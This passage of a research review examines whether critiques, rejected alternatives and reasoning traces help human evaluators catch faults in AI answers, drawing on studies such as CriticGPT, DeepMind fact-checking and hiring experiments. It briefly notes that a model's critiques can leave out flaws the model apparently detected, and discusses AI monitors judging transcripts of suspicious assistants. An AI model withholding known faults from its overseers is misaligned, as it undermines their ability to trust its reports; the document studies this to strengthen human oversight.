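An experiment could distinguish these effects by asking evaluators to rate the final answer and list its faults. If the answer looks better by contrast with the draft, or evaluators give the model credit for correcting itself, those who see the history should rate the answer higher but list just as many faults. The hit rate would then fall only where the better opinion led evaluators to accept an answer they were unsure about. Satisfaction of search and the effect of polish would instead lead them to list fewer faults, so the hit rate would fall even among evaluators who would reject any answer in which they had noticed a dangerous dose.

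## Do critiques help people find flaws?

The critique in the paracetamol history is about the duplicated ingredient, a fault the final answer no longer has. A second critique, written after the last revision, could have pointed out the 6 g limit, which is still in the answer. The two critiques would look much alike to an evaluator, even though the model may already have fixed the faults described in a critique of the draft.

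A revision history rarely contains a useful critique of the final answer. If a loop like *Self-Refine* stops because it has run out of rounds, the final answer is never critiqued. If it stops because the model finds nothing left to fix, the last critique covers the final answer but is always favourable. A fault in the final answer therefore appears in the history only if an earlier critique identified it and the revision failed to fix it.

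In nearly all the experiments, people saw fresh critiques of the same answer they were judging. These are favourable conditions for critiques, and the results only partly apply to critiques of a draft.

### Flaws in summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model far weaker than today's to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). In one example, the question is about the setting of a passage in which a quiet king does all the work himself. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

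Paid labellers then listed as many faults as they could in summaries of passages. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, either honestly or with a deliberate fault that was hard to detect.

With the critiques, labellers found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. In the deliberately misleading summaries, labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. That is an increase of two-thirds, although the paper's summary gives it as about half.

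The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the labellers' criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms made without help and 71% of those made with it. With help, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid criticisms per summary also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

The critiques' effect on judgements of sound answers is less clear. On the model's own summaries, labellers reported a fault in 54% of cases without critiques and 78% with them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody knew how many of those summaries really had a fault, and the model had to critique even perfect ones. Some of the change could therefore come from labellers becoming more suspicious (a lower criterion, c, in signal detection terms) rather than better at spotting faults. Saunders and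 colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

### Faults a model detects but does not name

The same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, as in most revision loops, so it matters whether a model's critiques mention every flaw it has detected. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between two answers to the same question. One used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to have a flaw. The other used the model's critiques, and treated an answer as poor if people judged the critique of it valid and severe.

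For summaries, the probability estimates picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The model apparently had information about the quality of a summary that was missing from its critiques. Among artificial tasks, the same gap appeared in logic puzzles, but the critiques did better in addition and reading comprehension. A less interesting explanation for the summary result is that a model could learn to associate a certain writing style with faulty answers without detecting any particular fault.

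An evaluator should therefore infer little from what a critique leaves out. The paracetamol critique doesn't mention the dose, but that is no evidence that the dose is safe. It isn't even good evidence that the model would have rated the answer as faultless.

### Real bugs and invented ones

OpenAI's next critic was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained to find mistakes in programs written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They needed mistakes they knew were there, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on the rankings.

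CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and sometimes because they didn't know the software library.

The critics also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many claims CriticGPT made, but they did not know which balance between finding real bugs and inventing them would help evaluators most.

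"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tested teams, by giving contractors CriticGPT's comments as the starting text for their own review. The teams' reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they helped mainly by removing bad criticism rather than by finding what CriticGPT had missed.

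Medicine shows a similar pattern. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) covers 8,723 judgements of single cases across six clinical settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The paper contrasts this with a coding benchmark on which the AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. Whether a team beats both of its members seems to depend a good deal on how capable each is alone.

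McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic objected to an answer, a second person read it with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second readers without a critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This difference is weaker evidence for critiques than it looks, because the 24% covers only answers to which the critic had objected, and these may have been worse to begin with. Some readers may also have deferred to the critique.

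OpenAI has since built a code reviewer for everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), its developers explain that they accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to make this quantity as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

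Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. They found many comments worth acting on, though a change doesn't prove the comment was right. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", since a team might treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a revision history that ends in a favourable critique.

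### Where reviewers look

People who start from a critique may also search less widely. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals. The developers reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted faults. They started each review with either no critique, a review by ChatGPT, or a review that listed every planted fault and that they believed was automatically generated. The researchers collected 24 reviews of the same programs for each starting point.

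| Starting point | Planted faults in the final review | Issues reported, on average | Different lines commented on, all reviewers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Median 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | Median 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers who received them found very few more. Their final reviews were longer, but most of the extra issues were minor. They stayed close to the lines that ChatGPT had commented on, whereas developers who started without a review looked at more varied parts of the code. ChatGPT missed a serious fault in a program that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

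The experiment was small. Its best estimate is that ChatGPT's review did not change the odds of finding a planted fault, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to twice the odds. The review saved no time and did not make the developers more confident. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of automated code reviewers, still cites the result as a caution against trusting such reviews too much.

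Spadini and colleagues had found no clear sign that an earlier reviewer's comment distracts people from other bugs. The amount of criticism may explain the difference. Their developers saw one comment, while ChatGPT's reviews raised nearly nine issues on average and could be mistaken for complete reviews. A revision history with several rounds of critique would be more like the ChatGPT reviews.

The same narrowing may occur in academic reviewing. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference submission and scored the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The paper raises anchoring as a concern, but four scores on one submission could easily agree by chance.

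### A fact-check in pieces

A critique can contain several things at once: a verdict, the reasons for it, and evidence that the reader can check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated these at Google DeepMind. Their participants had to decide whether a single sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already established the correct verdicts. An AI fact-checker worked on the same sentences as follows:

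1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for each claim.
3. It selected quotations from the search results as evidence.
4. It explained, with reference to the evidence, whether each claim was accurate.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual participants 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people were. Jain and colleagues focused on these sentences because a company could send such cases to people and let the AI decide the rest. These sentences were hard for the AI, but not necessarily the hardest for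 people.

The main comparison used ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help. Eight saw different selections from the fact-check, ranging from the search results alone to everything, including the confidence score. The last group saw two opposing fact-checks, as in a debate. The displays carried warnings that the information could be misleading.

Only the display with search results and quoted evidence, but no reasoning or verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy. Participants who saw it were right 73.3% of the time. Unassisted accuracy is 69.3% in the paper's main chart but 67.3% in its statistical appendix. The table uses 67.3% because it fits the separate results for sentences on which the AI was right and those on which it was wrong.

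| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated from the other figures) |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts together made people much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. People who saw the overall verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning or evidence, also did significantly worse on the sentences the AI had misjudged. When they saw only the verdict, the drop was not statistically significant. Search results alone made no clear difference, perhaps because participants had too much to read and no guidance on what mattered.

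Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If the same rates held elsewhere, the addition would improve overall accuracy only where the AI was right more than roughly 74% of the time. The AI was right about 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences, so the addition would have helped there, but participants would still have reached only about 81%, less than if they had simply accepted the AI's verdicts.

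These results don't directly give hit rates or false-alarm rates, because the table groups the sentences by whether the AI judged them correctly, not by whether they were accurate. A wrong verdict from the AI could lead a participant to accept a false sentence or to reject a true one. For a company worried about dangerous answers, accepting a false sentence would usually be worse.

### Practice and payment

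The evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly when Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of participants, who by then had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Accuracy fell to 70.0% with the fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

Financial incentives may not stop evaluators from accepting an AI's wrong verdict. In another version of the experiment, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted participants on the sentences the AI had misjudged. Professional evaluators resemble the practised participants more than the new ones, so the case for showing them an AI's verdict looks weak, at least when the AI's confidence is low.

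Being able to check an answer doesn't always protect people from its errors either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants long answers from an older GPT-4 model and let them research the claims online. One group also received the model's guidance on how to check its answer. The guidance brought no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Critiques in a revision history also usually come from the model being evaluated, whereas the useful display in the DeepMind experiment consisted of quotations from outside sources.

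### When the fault is already gone

The DeepMind results suggest a distinction between critiques that give the evaluator something to check and critiques that only deliver a verdict. This distinction should matter for revision histories too. Anyone can compare a critique such as "the remedy also contains paracetamol" with the packet and the final answer, but an evaluator can only believe or ignore a verdict such as ChatGPT's "everything looks good" in Madaan and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

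Jain and colleagues tested fact-checks of the sentence that people were judging. They didn't test criticism of an earlier version, so applying their results to critiques of a draft is an extrapolation. A harsh critique of a draft could bias evaluators for or against the corrected answer, just as the draft itself could.

Even a checkable critique of the draft directs the evaluator to faults the model may have already fixed. It helps them confirm the repairs, but any remaining faults are ones that the critique did not name or the revision did not fix. An evaluator with a draft critique mainly needs to add what the critic missed, but the contractors who worked with CriticGPT mostly deleted comments and seldom added any.

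Tufano and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how many faults reviewers might miss in a revised program. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and a model finds and fixes 42 before a reviewer sees it. The developers who started from ChatGPT's review found about 50 faults in 100, including those ChatGPT had found, so they caught about 8 of the 58 it missed, or one in seven. This estimate mixes an average with a median, and the 58 were probably harder to find than the rest, so unassisted reviewers would not have found half of them either. Reviewers might also search more widely if they knew that the model had already repaired the lines it criticised, but no experiment in this group tested that.

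The formula from Trębacz and colleagues helps to show when a draft critique would be worth an evaluator's time. Here, P(correct) is the probability that the fault is still in the final answer. Suppose catching a fault adds 100 units of value, checking a comment subtracts 5 and a false alarm subtracts 10. If the revision fixes nine out of ten faults named in the critique, showing a comment is worth 10 − 5 − 9 = −4 units, so the evaluator would be better off without it. If the evaluator can see at a glance that a fault is gone, checking might subtract only 1 unit and a false alarm nothing, which would raise the value to 9. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quotation from the answer. Doing the same in a draft critique would let the evaluator see quickly whether the quoted passage is still in the final answer.

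## Does seeing rejected alternatives help?

A critique helps only with the faults it points out, but an alternative answer can expose a fault that nobody has noticed. Suppose the system answered the paracetamol question several times and sent the user an answer that gives a limit of 6 g, while one of the rejected answers gives 4 g. Neither answer mentions a mistake, but an evaluator who sees both knows that at least one figure is wrong.

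A figure that appears in both the draft and the final answer is only weak evidence that the figure is correct, because the model reads the draft before writing the answer and may have copied it. Agreement between separate attempts is slightly stronger evidence, because the model writes each one without seeing the others, but they all come from one model with the same gaps in its knowledge.

Rejected outputs also help overseers judge the model, because they are samples of what other users might receive. If 1 attempt in 20 recommends an overdose and the system sends out first attempts, about 500 of every 10,000 people who ask will get that advice. Seeing 20 safe attempts would not rule this out, because even a model with 14% unsafe attempts would produce 20 safe ones in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

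### Disagreement as a warning

When a model's attempts disagree, it is more likely to be wrong, as with the AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested.

Disagreement among a model's answers does not warn of errors on every kind of task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. Measures of agreement scored roughly 70% on 191 varied, difficult questions, but 51% on transcripts where the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Only 30 of those 306 transcripts had the separate answers needed for this calculation, but the model's stated confidence, available for all 306, did no better. On one set of transcripts,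 the model was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident.

A single alternative usually won't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model wrongly gives 6 g in 90% of its attempts, one extra attempt will differ from a 6 g answer only 10% of the time. With ten extra attempts, the chance that at least one differs rises to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But a model that correctly gives 4 g in 90% of its attempts will produce differing answers just as often, so a difference doesn't show which figure is right.

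Most differences between attempts matter less than a disagreement about the dose. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son et al., 2024) compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses and found that the most frequent difference was paraphrase. Other pairs had the same main answer with different supporting details. An evaluator would have to read past all of these differences to find a disagreement about the dose.

### The model's two likeliest answers

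Xu and colleagues also tested whether alternatives help people. They took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and had it write its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Forty-six people without specialist training saw both answers before giving their own. On the 122 questions used for the final comparison, their individual accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the AI alone. Taking a majority vote on each question reduced the benefit, because it raised unassisted accuracy to 35.2% but assisted accuracy to only 38.5%.

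The table separates the questions by whether the AI's own answer, the most common of its 20 attempts, was right.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain in percentage points (95% interval) | 17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) | 5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied too heavily on the suggestions. When the AI was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and were right in 22.0% of those cases. Those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. But participants chose whether to follow the AI, so the ones who rejected its suggestions may have known more about the subject. Accuracy also did not fall when the AI was wrong, although it had when Jain and colleagues showed people the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Even the difference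 between the two gains may be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the intervals puts it anywhere from −2 to 26 points.

The suggestions seemed to help most when they made an answer easier to check, for instance by giving readers of a long text something specific to look for. On tedious questions, people used the suggestions as a shortcut instead of working through the problem. Xu and colleagues noticed that some participants favoured the first suggestion and dismissed the second, even when the second was correct. They inferred this from individual cases and did not vary the order of the suggestions. On 20 questions, most participants got the answer wrong even though a correct suggestion was on the screen.

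Most of these tasks required people to produce an answer, whereas an evaluator judges one that already exists. The suspicious-assistant transcripts are closer to an evaluator's work. On those, accuracy rose from 51% to 69% across the three sets combined, but there were only 17 transcripts. Where the suggestions changed a wrong majority verdict to a right one, the assistant had been misbehaving, so at least some of the improvement came from detecting real misbehavior. The experiment was too small to show how the suggestions affected false alarms.

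### Arguments for both sides

A system can also produce an alternative on purpose by having the model argue for the opposite conclusion. In the debate condition of the DeepMind experiment, Jain and colleagues showed participants two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

When the AI's verdict was wrong, these participants did no worse than people without help, so the second fact-check seems to have removed the over-reliance that a single one caused. But they did no better when the AI was right, and their overall accuracy was significantly lower than that of people who saw only search results and quoted evidence. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored the debate. Alternatively, they may have read it, found both sides plausible and fallen back on their own opinion.

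Seeing arguments for both sides may also make people more suspicious of both right and wrong answers. There was a hint of this in Palod and colleagues' results on exam problems.

A commissioned counterargument also doesn't indicate that the model was uncertain if the system always produces one. The same is true of a display that always shows the model's two most likely answers, because a 4 g answer and a 6 g answer look equally important whether the model was split 11 to 9 or 19 to 1. The evaluator needs to see how many times the model gave each answer, along with the answers themselves.

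### Do people notice contradictions?

Alternatives can serve as a warning only if people notice the disagreement and act on it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. When its responses conflicted, participants often asked further questions. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car appeared in 2008, then that it appeared in 2006. The participant checked the details over three more rounds and reached the right answer.

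In a larger experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. For 3 of the 12 questions, the explanation for the wrong answer contradicted itself. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself with figures that disproved the answer, and 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent. Their accuracy was 30.3% with the contradiction and 16.7% without it, compared with an average of about 27% when they saw no explanation, so the contradiction did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

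The contradictions Kim and colleagues studied arose naturally in three questions, not by random assignment, so those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment provides no evidence about false alarms. The conflicting statements were also in the same short paragraph, whereas an evaluator comparing two outputs would have to find them in separate texts.

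Lee and colleagues gave 252 people one, two or three separate AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The passages named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. Conflicting passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability and improved their scores on questions about what they had read. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three, so more alternatives are not necessarily better. The study used a single question, and the researchers edited the passages by hand to control where they differed, which probably made the conflict easier to spot than in ordinary outputs. The comprehension questions also tested what people understood, not whether they would have rejected the wrong passage.

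### Seeing what is missing

Rejected outputs may help even when nothing in them contradicts the final answer. Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, where people see options side by side, from separate evaluation, where they see only one. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary tended to offer more, though that difference alone could have been chance (p = 0.1). The reversal between joint and separate evaluation was highly significant.

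Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. When people see one option alone, they judge it mostly by the features that are easy to judge. A second option gives them a point of comparison for the features that are hard to judge.

He found the same pattern when 112 students set a salary for a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

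| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate seen alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Comparison raised the offer to the more experienced candidate by $6,400 and barely changed the other.

Completeness is harder to judge in an AI answer than tone or layout, because nothing in the text shows that a warning is missing. An evaluator who read only the first paracetamol draft might find it clear and helpful. If they also saw an alternative that warned about the cold remedy, they would realise what the draft lacked. In a similar case from Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware gave a higher value to 24 intact pieces than to a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

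People don't always need an alternative to make this kind of judgement. In another of Hsee's experiments, the hard-to-judge feature was a CD player's sound distortion, expressed as a percentage. When students learned the best and worst values on the market, the reversal disappeared. The NHS limit could serve as a similar reference point for an evaluator, and it is a more reliable standard than another of the model's attempts.

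### Better or acceptable?

An evaluator judging safety must decide whether an answer is acceptable, not just whether it is better than another. But seeing an alternative can change what people find acceptable. In a study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, reviewed by Hsee and colleagues, people imagined a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw both settlements together, 75% judged the unequal one more acceptable, but when they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. The question also changed from a choice to a rating scale, so seeing the options together may not explain the whole reversal. The dispute also had no right answer, whereas a dose of 6 g is unsafe whatever people compare it with.

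An extra option can also influence people through the decoy effect. Suppose an evaluator must choose between a thorough answer that is hard to read and a brief one that is clear. Under the decoy effect, adding a third answer that is similar to the thorough one but worse in every way would make the evaluator more likely to choose the thorough one. Researchers dispute how reliably the effect replicates. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that a third option also changed preference reversals between joint and separate evaluation.

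The decoy effect influences choices among several options, so it would matter to someone picking which of several outputs to release. It matters less for an evaluator who sees one final answer with one rejected output and must accept or refuse the final answer. A contrast effect is the more likely danger for that evaluator, since it needs only one poor alternative.

Researchers have long debated whether people evaluating computer-written text should rate each text alone or compare texts. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys the evidence, which comes from older systems. Some researchers found that rating scales were unintuitive and that agreement between raters was low, and that comparisons partly solved these problems. Others found that both methods ranked the texts in much the same order. These results are mostly about consistency and ranking. Evaluators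 could agree perfectly on which of two paracetamol answers is better without noticing that both recommend an overdose. Similarly, Gehrmann and colleagues argue that finding serious faults requires establishing how good a model is, not just selecting the best one.

### The less bad of two answers

Whether an alternative helps probably depends on how it differs from the final answer. Suppose the final answer gives a limit of 6 g and the evaluator doesn't know the correct limit. A rejected output that gives 4 g is a reason for the evaluator to look it up. One that gives 8 g could also prompt a check, but it might instead make 6 g seem cautious. If both give 6 g, the evaluator may take the agreement as confirmation. None of these experiments tested whether a worse alternative leads people to approve an unsafe answer.

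The way the system chooses its final answer affects which alternatives an evaluator sees. If it picks the output that scores best on an automatic test, the evaluator will usually see that output beside alternatives that look worse. A random selection of attempts would give a fairer picture of the model. The most useful alternative for exposing a fault in the final answer would be one that disagrees with it about something the evaluator can check, or that contains a warning it lacks, even if the alternative is worse overall. An output that gives the correct limit of 4 g but forgets the cold remedy should be rejected, yet seeing it would still reveal the overdose to the evaluator.

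## Do people judge better when they can read the model's reasoning?

A reasoning trace can contain alternatives that the model rejected. If the model considered a limit of 4 g before settling on 6 g, an evaluator who reads the trace sees both figures and knows which came last. Traces are the closest thing to a revision history that researchers have tested on people.

One trace that Palod and colleagues reproduce shows the resemblance. While solving an integral, DeepSeek R1 applies a shortcut for symmetric functions. It then writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?", derives the shortcut again and reaches the right answer. The reader sees a first attempt, a doubt and a check. Another model's summary of the same trace gives the shortcut without mentioning the doubt.

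Even so, no experiment with reasoning traces shows people a draft and revision labeled as such, so readers have to work out for themselves which parts of a trace the model has abandoned.

### Answers that people cannot check

Palod and colleagues chose exam problems too hard for their participants, so that people would have to depend on the material they were shown. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Besides the groups who read the trace or the arguments for and against, three more groups of 25 saw the answer alone, a summary of the trace, or an argument that the answer was right. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards. The table also gives d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

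| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. Precision and recall figures elsewhere in the paper are consistent with this, implying that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers without the trace, 55% with it and 47% with both sides. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. If the trace had only persuaded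 people, they should have accepted more wrong answers too. The one-sided argument came closer to having that effect, and Kim and colleagues also found that explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Signal detection theory explains the results better. People who read the trace were more reluctant to reject any answer (the criterion c rose from 0.18 to 0.39), but they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Together, these changes led them to accept more right answers while rejecting about as many wrong ones.

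The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was highest for people who saw the answer alone (47.3%, against 41.9% with the trace). Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but all five groups had the same limited knowledge, so that is no reason to dismiss the comparison.

The experiment is small, though. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a range of −3 to 16 percentage points for the trace's effect on accuracy. The true uncertainty is larger because each person made eight judgements.

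Taken at face value, the rates suggest that a trace would save work without making anyone safer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed. Evaluators who saw only the answers would catch 23 of the flawed ones and wrongly reject 376 sound ones. With the trace, they would still catch 23 but wrongly reject only 238. With arguments for and against, they would catch 27 and wrongly reject 307. A company that worries mainly about dangerous answers would gain only time from the trace, though it could spend that time on checking.

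People's sense of having understood the trace was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. They also found the one-sided argument helpful more often than the trace (83.0% against 56.5%), although the argument had played no part in producing the answer.

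The benefit of seeing the trace seems to depend on what the reader already knows. When participants said they could not solve a problem, their accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. When they said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. The problems were so hard that few judgements can have fallen into this second category, so the apparent harm may be due to chance.

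### When the reader knows more than the model

An evaluator may know something that the model doesn't. A pharmacist might have the user's medical record, which mentions liver disease, while the model has only the question. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, set up this kind of situation with 752 people in the role of hiring managers:

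1. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 20 candidates from ratings of their education and experience. The AI, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same information.
2. They judged another 20 candidates with one more rating, for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have it.
3. For every candidate, they first decided alone. They then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds.

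One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The second read a brief line of reasoning, and the third read three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, people know more | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
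| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The participants knew that the AI lacked the most important fact, and they overruled it more often once they had that fact. But those who had read its reasoning did so less, and they gained less from knowing the fact. The difference between 18.2 and 15.0 points is less than one decision in 20.

Part of that difference may reflect a higher starting point rather than harm. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy while people and the AI had the same information, so the groups that read it had less left to gain. The higher agreement in the second half is more direct evidence that the reasoning swayed people when it should not have.

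Shortening the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that people were responding more to its presence than to its content. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their thinking, described the time spent thinking as a sign of effort, and participants here may have seen the reasoning in a similar way. The reasoning was about education and experience, so it could not help them judge personality fit.

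Summaries can raise trust in the same way without improving results. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked through ten logic problems of the kind used in American law-school admissions, with an AI that got five of them right.

| What the AI provided | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
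| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary of the reasoning, with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then the answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Comparing the summary with the answer alone is cleaner, because the same model, GPT-5, produced both. People trusted the AI more when they saw the summary, but they did no better. This comparison is also the closest to what most evaluators outside the leading American developers could see, since those companies give their customers a summary at most.

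The worse result with the full trace is harder to interpret because it came from a different, wordier model, gpt-oss-20b, and participants had to press a button to see its answer. Either difference could have lowered their scores. The participants were also solving problems rather than judging finished answers.

### Which errors do readers notice?

A trace can alert an evaluator to a fault only if the evaluator notices something wrong in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do, using 800 participants who each read a single trace. In each trace, a model judged from an image and a short description of a social situation whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound traces, planted one kind of error in most of them, and then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error,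 how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Trace | Share of people who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

In the paracetamol case, a trace might contradict itself by giving the limit first as 4 g and then as 6 g, or it might leave out a step, such as considering what is in the cold remedy. Readers would be much more likely to notice the contradiction, because both figures are on the page, whereas they have to think of the missing step themselves.

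When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the errors in six models' ordinary reasoning on 200 such scenarios, missing steps were also the most common type for every model. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people leave out obvious steps too, and participants may have passed over an omission because they could fill it in.

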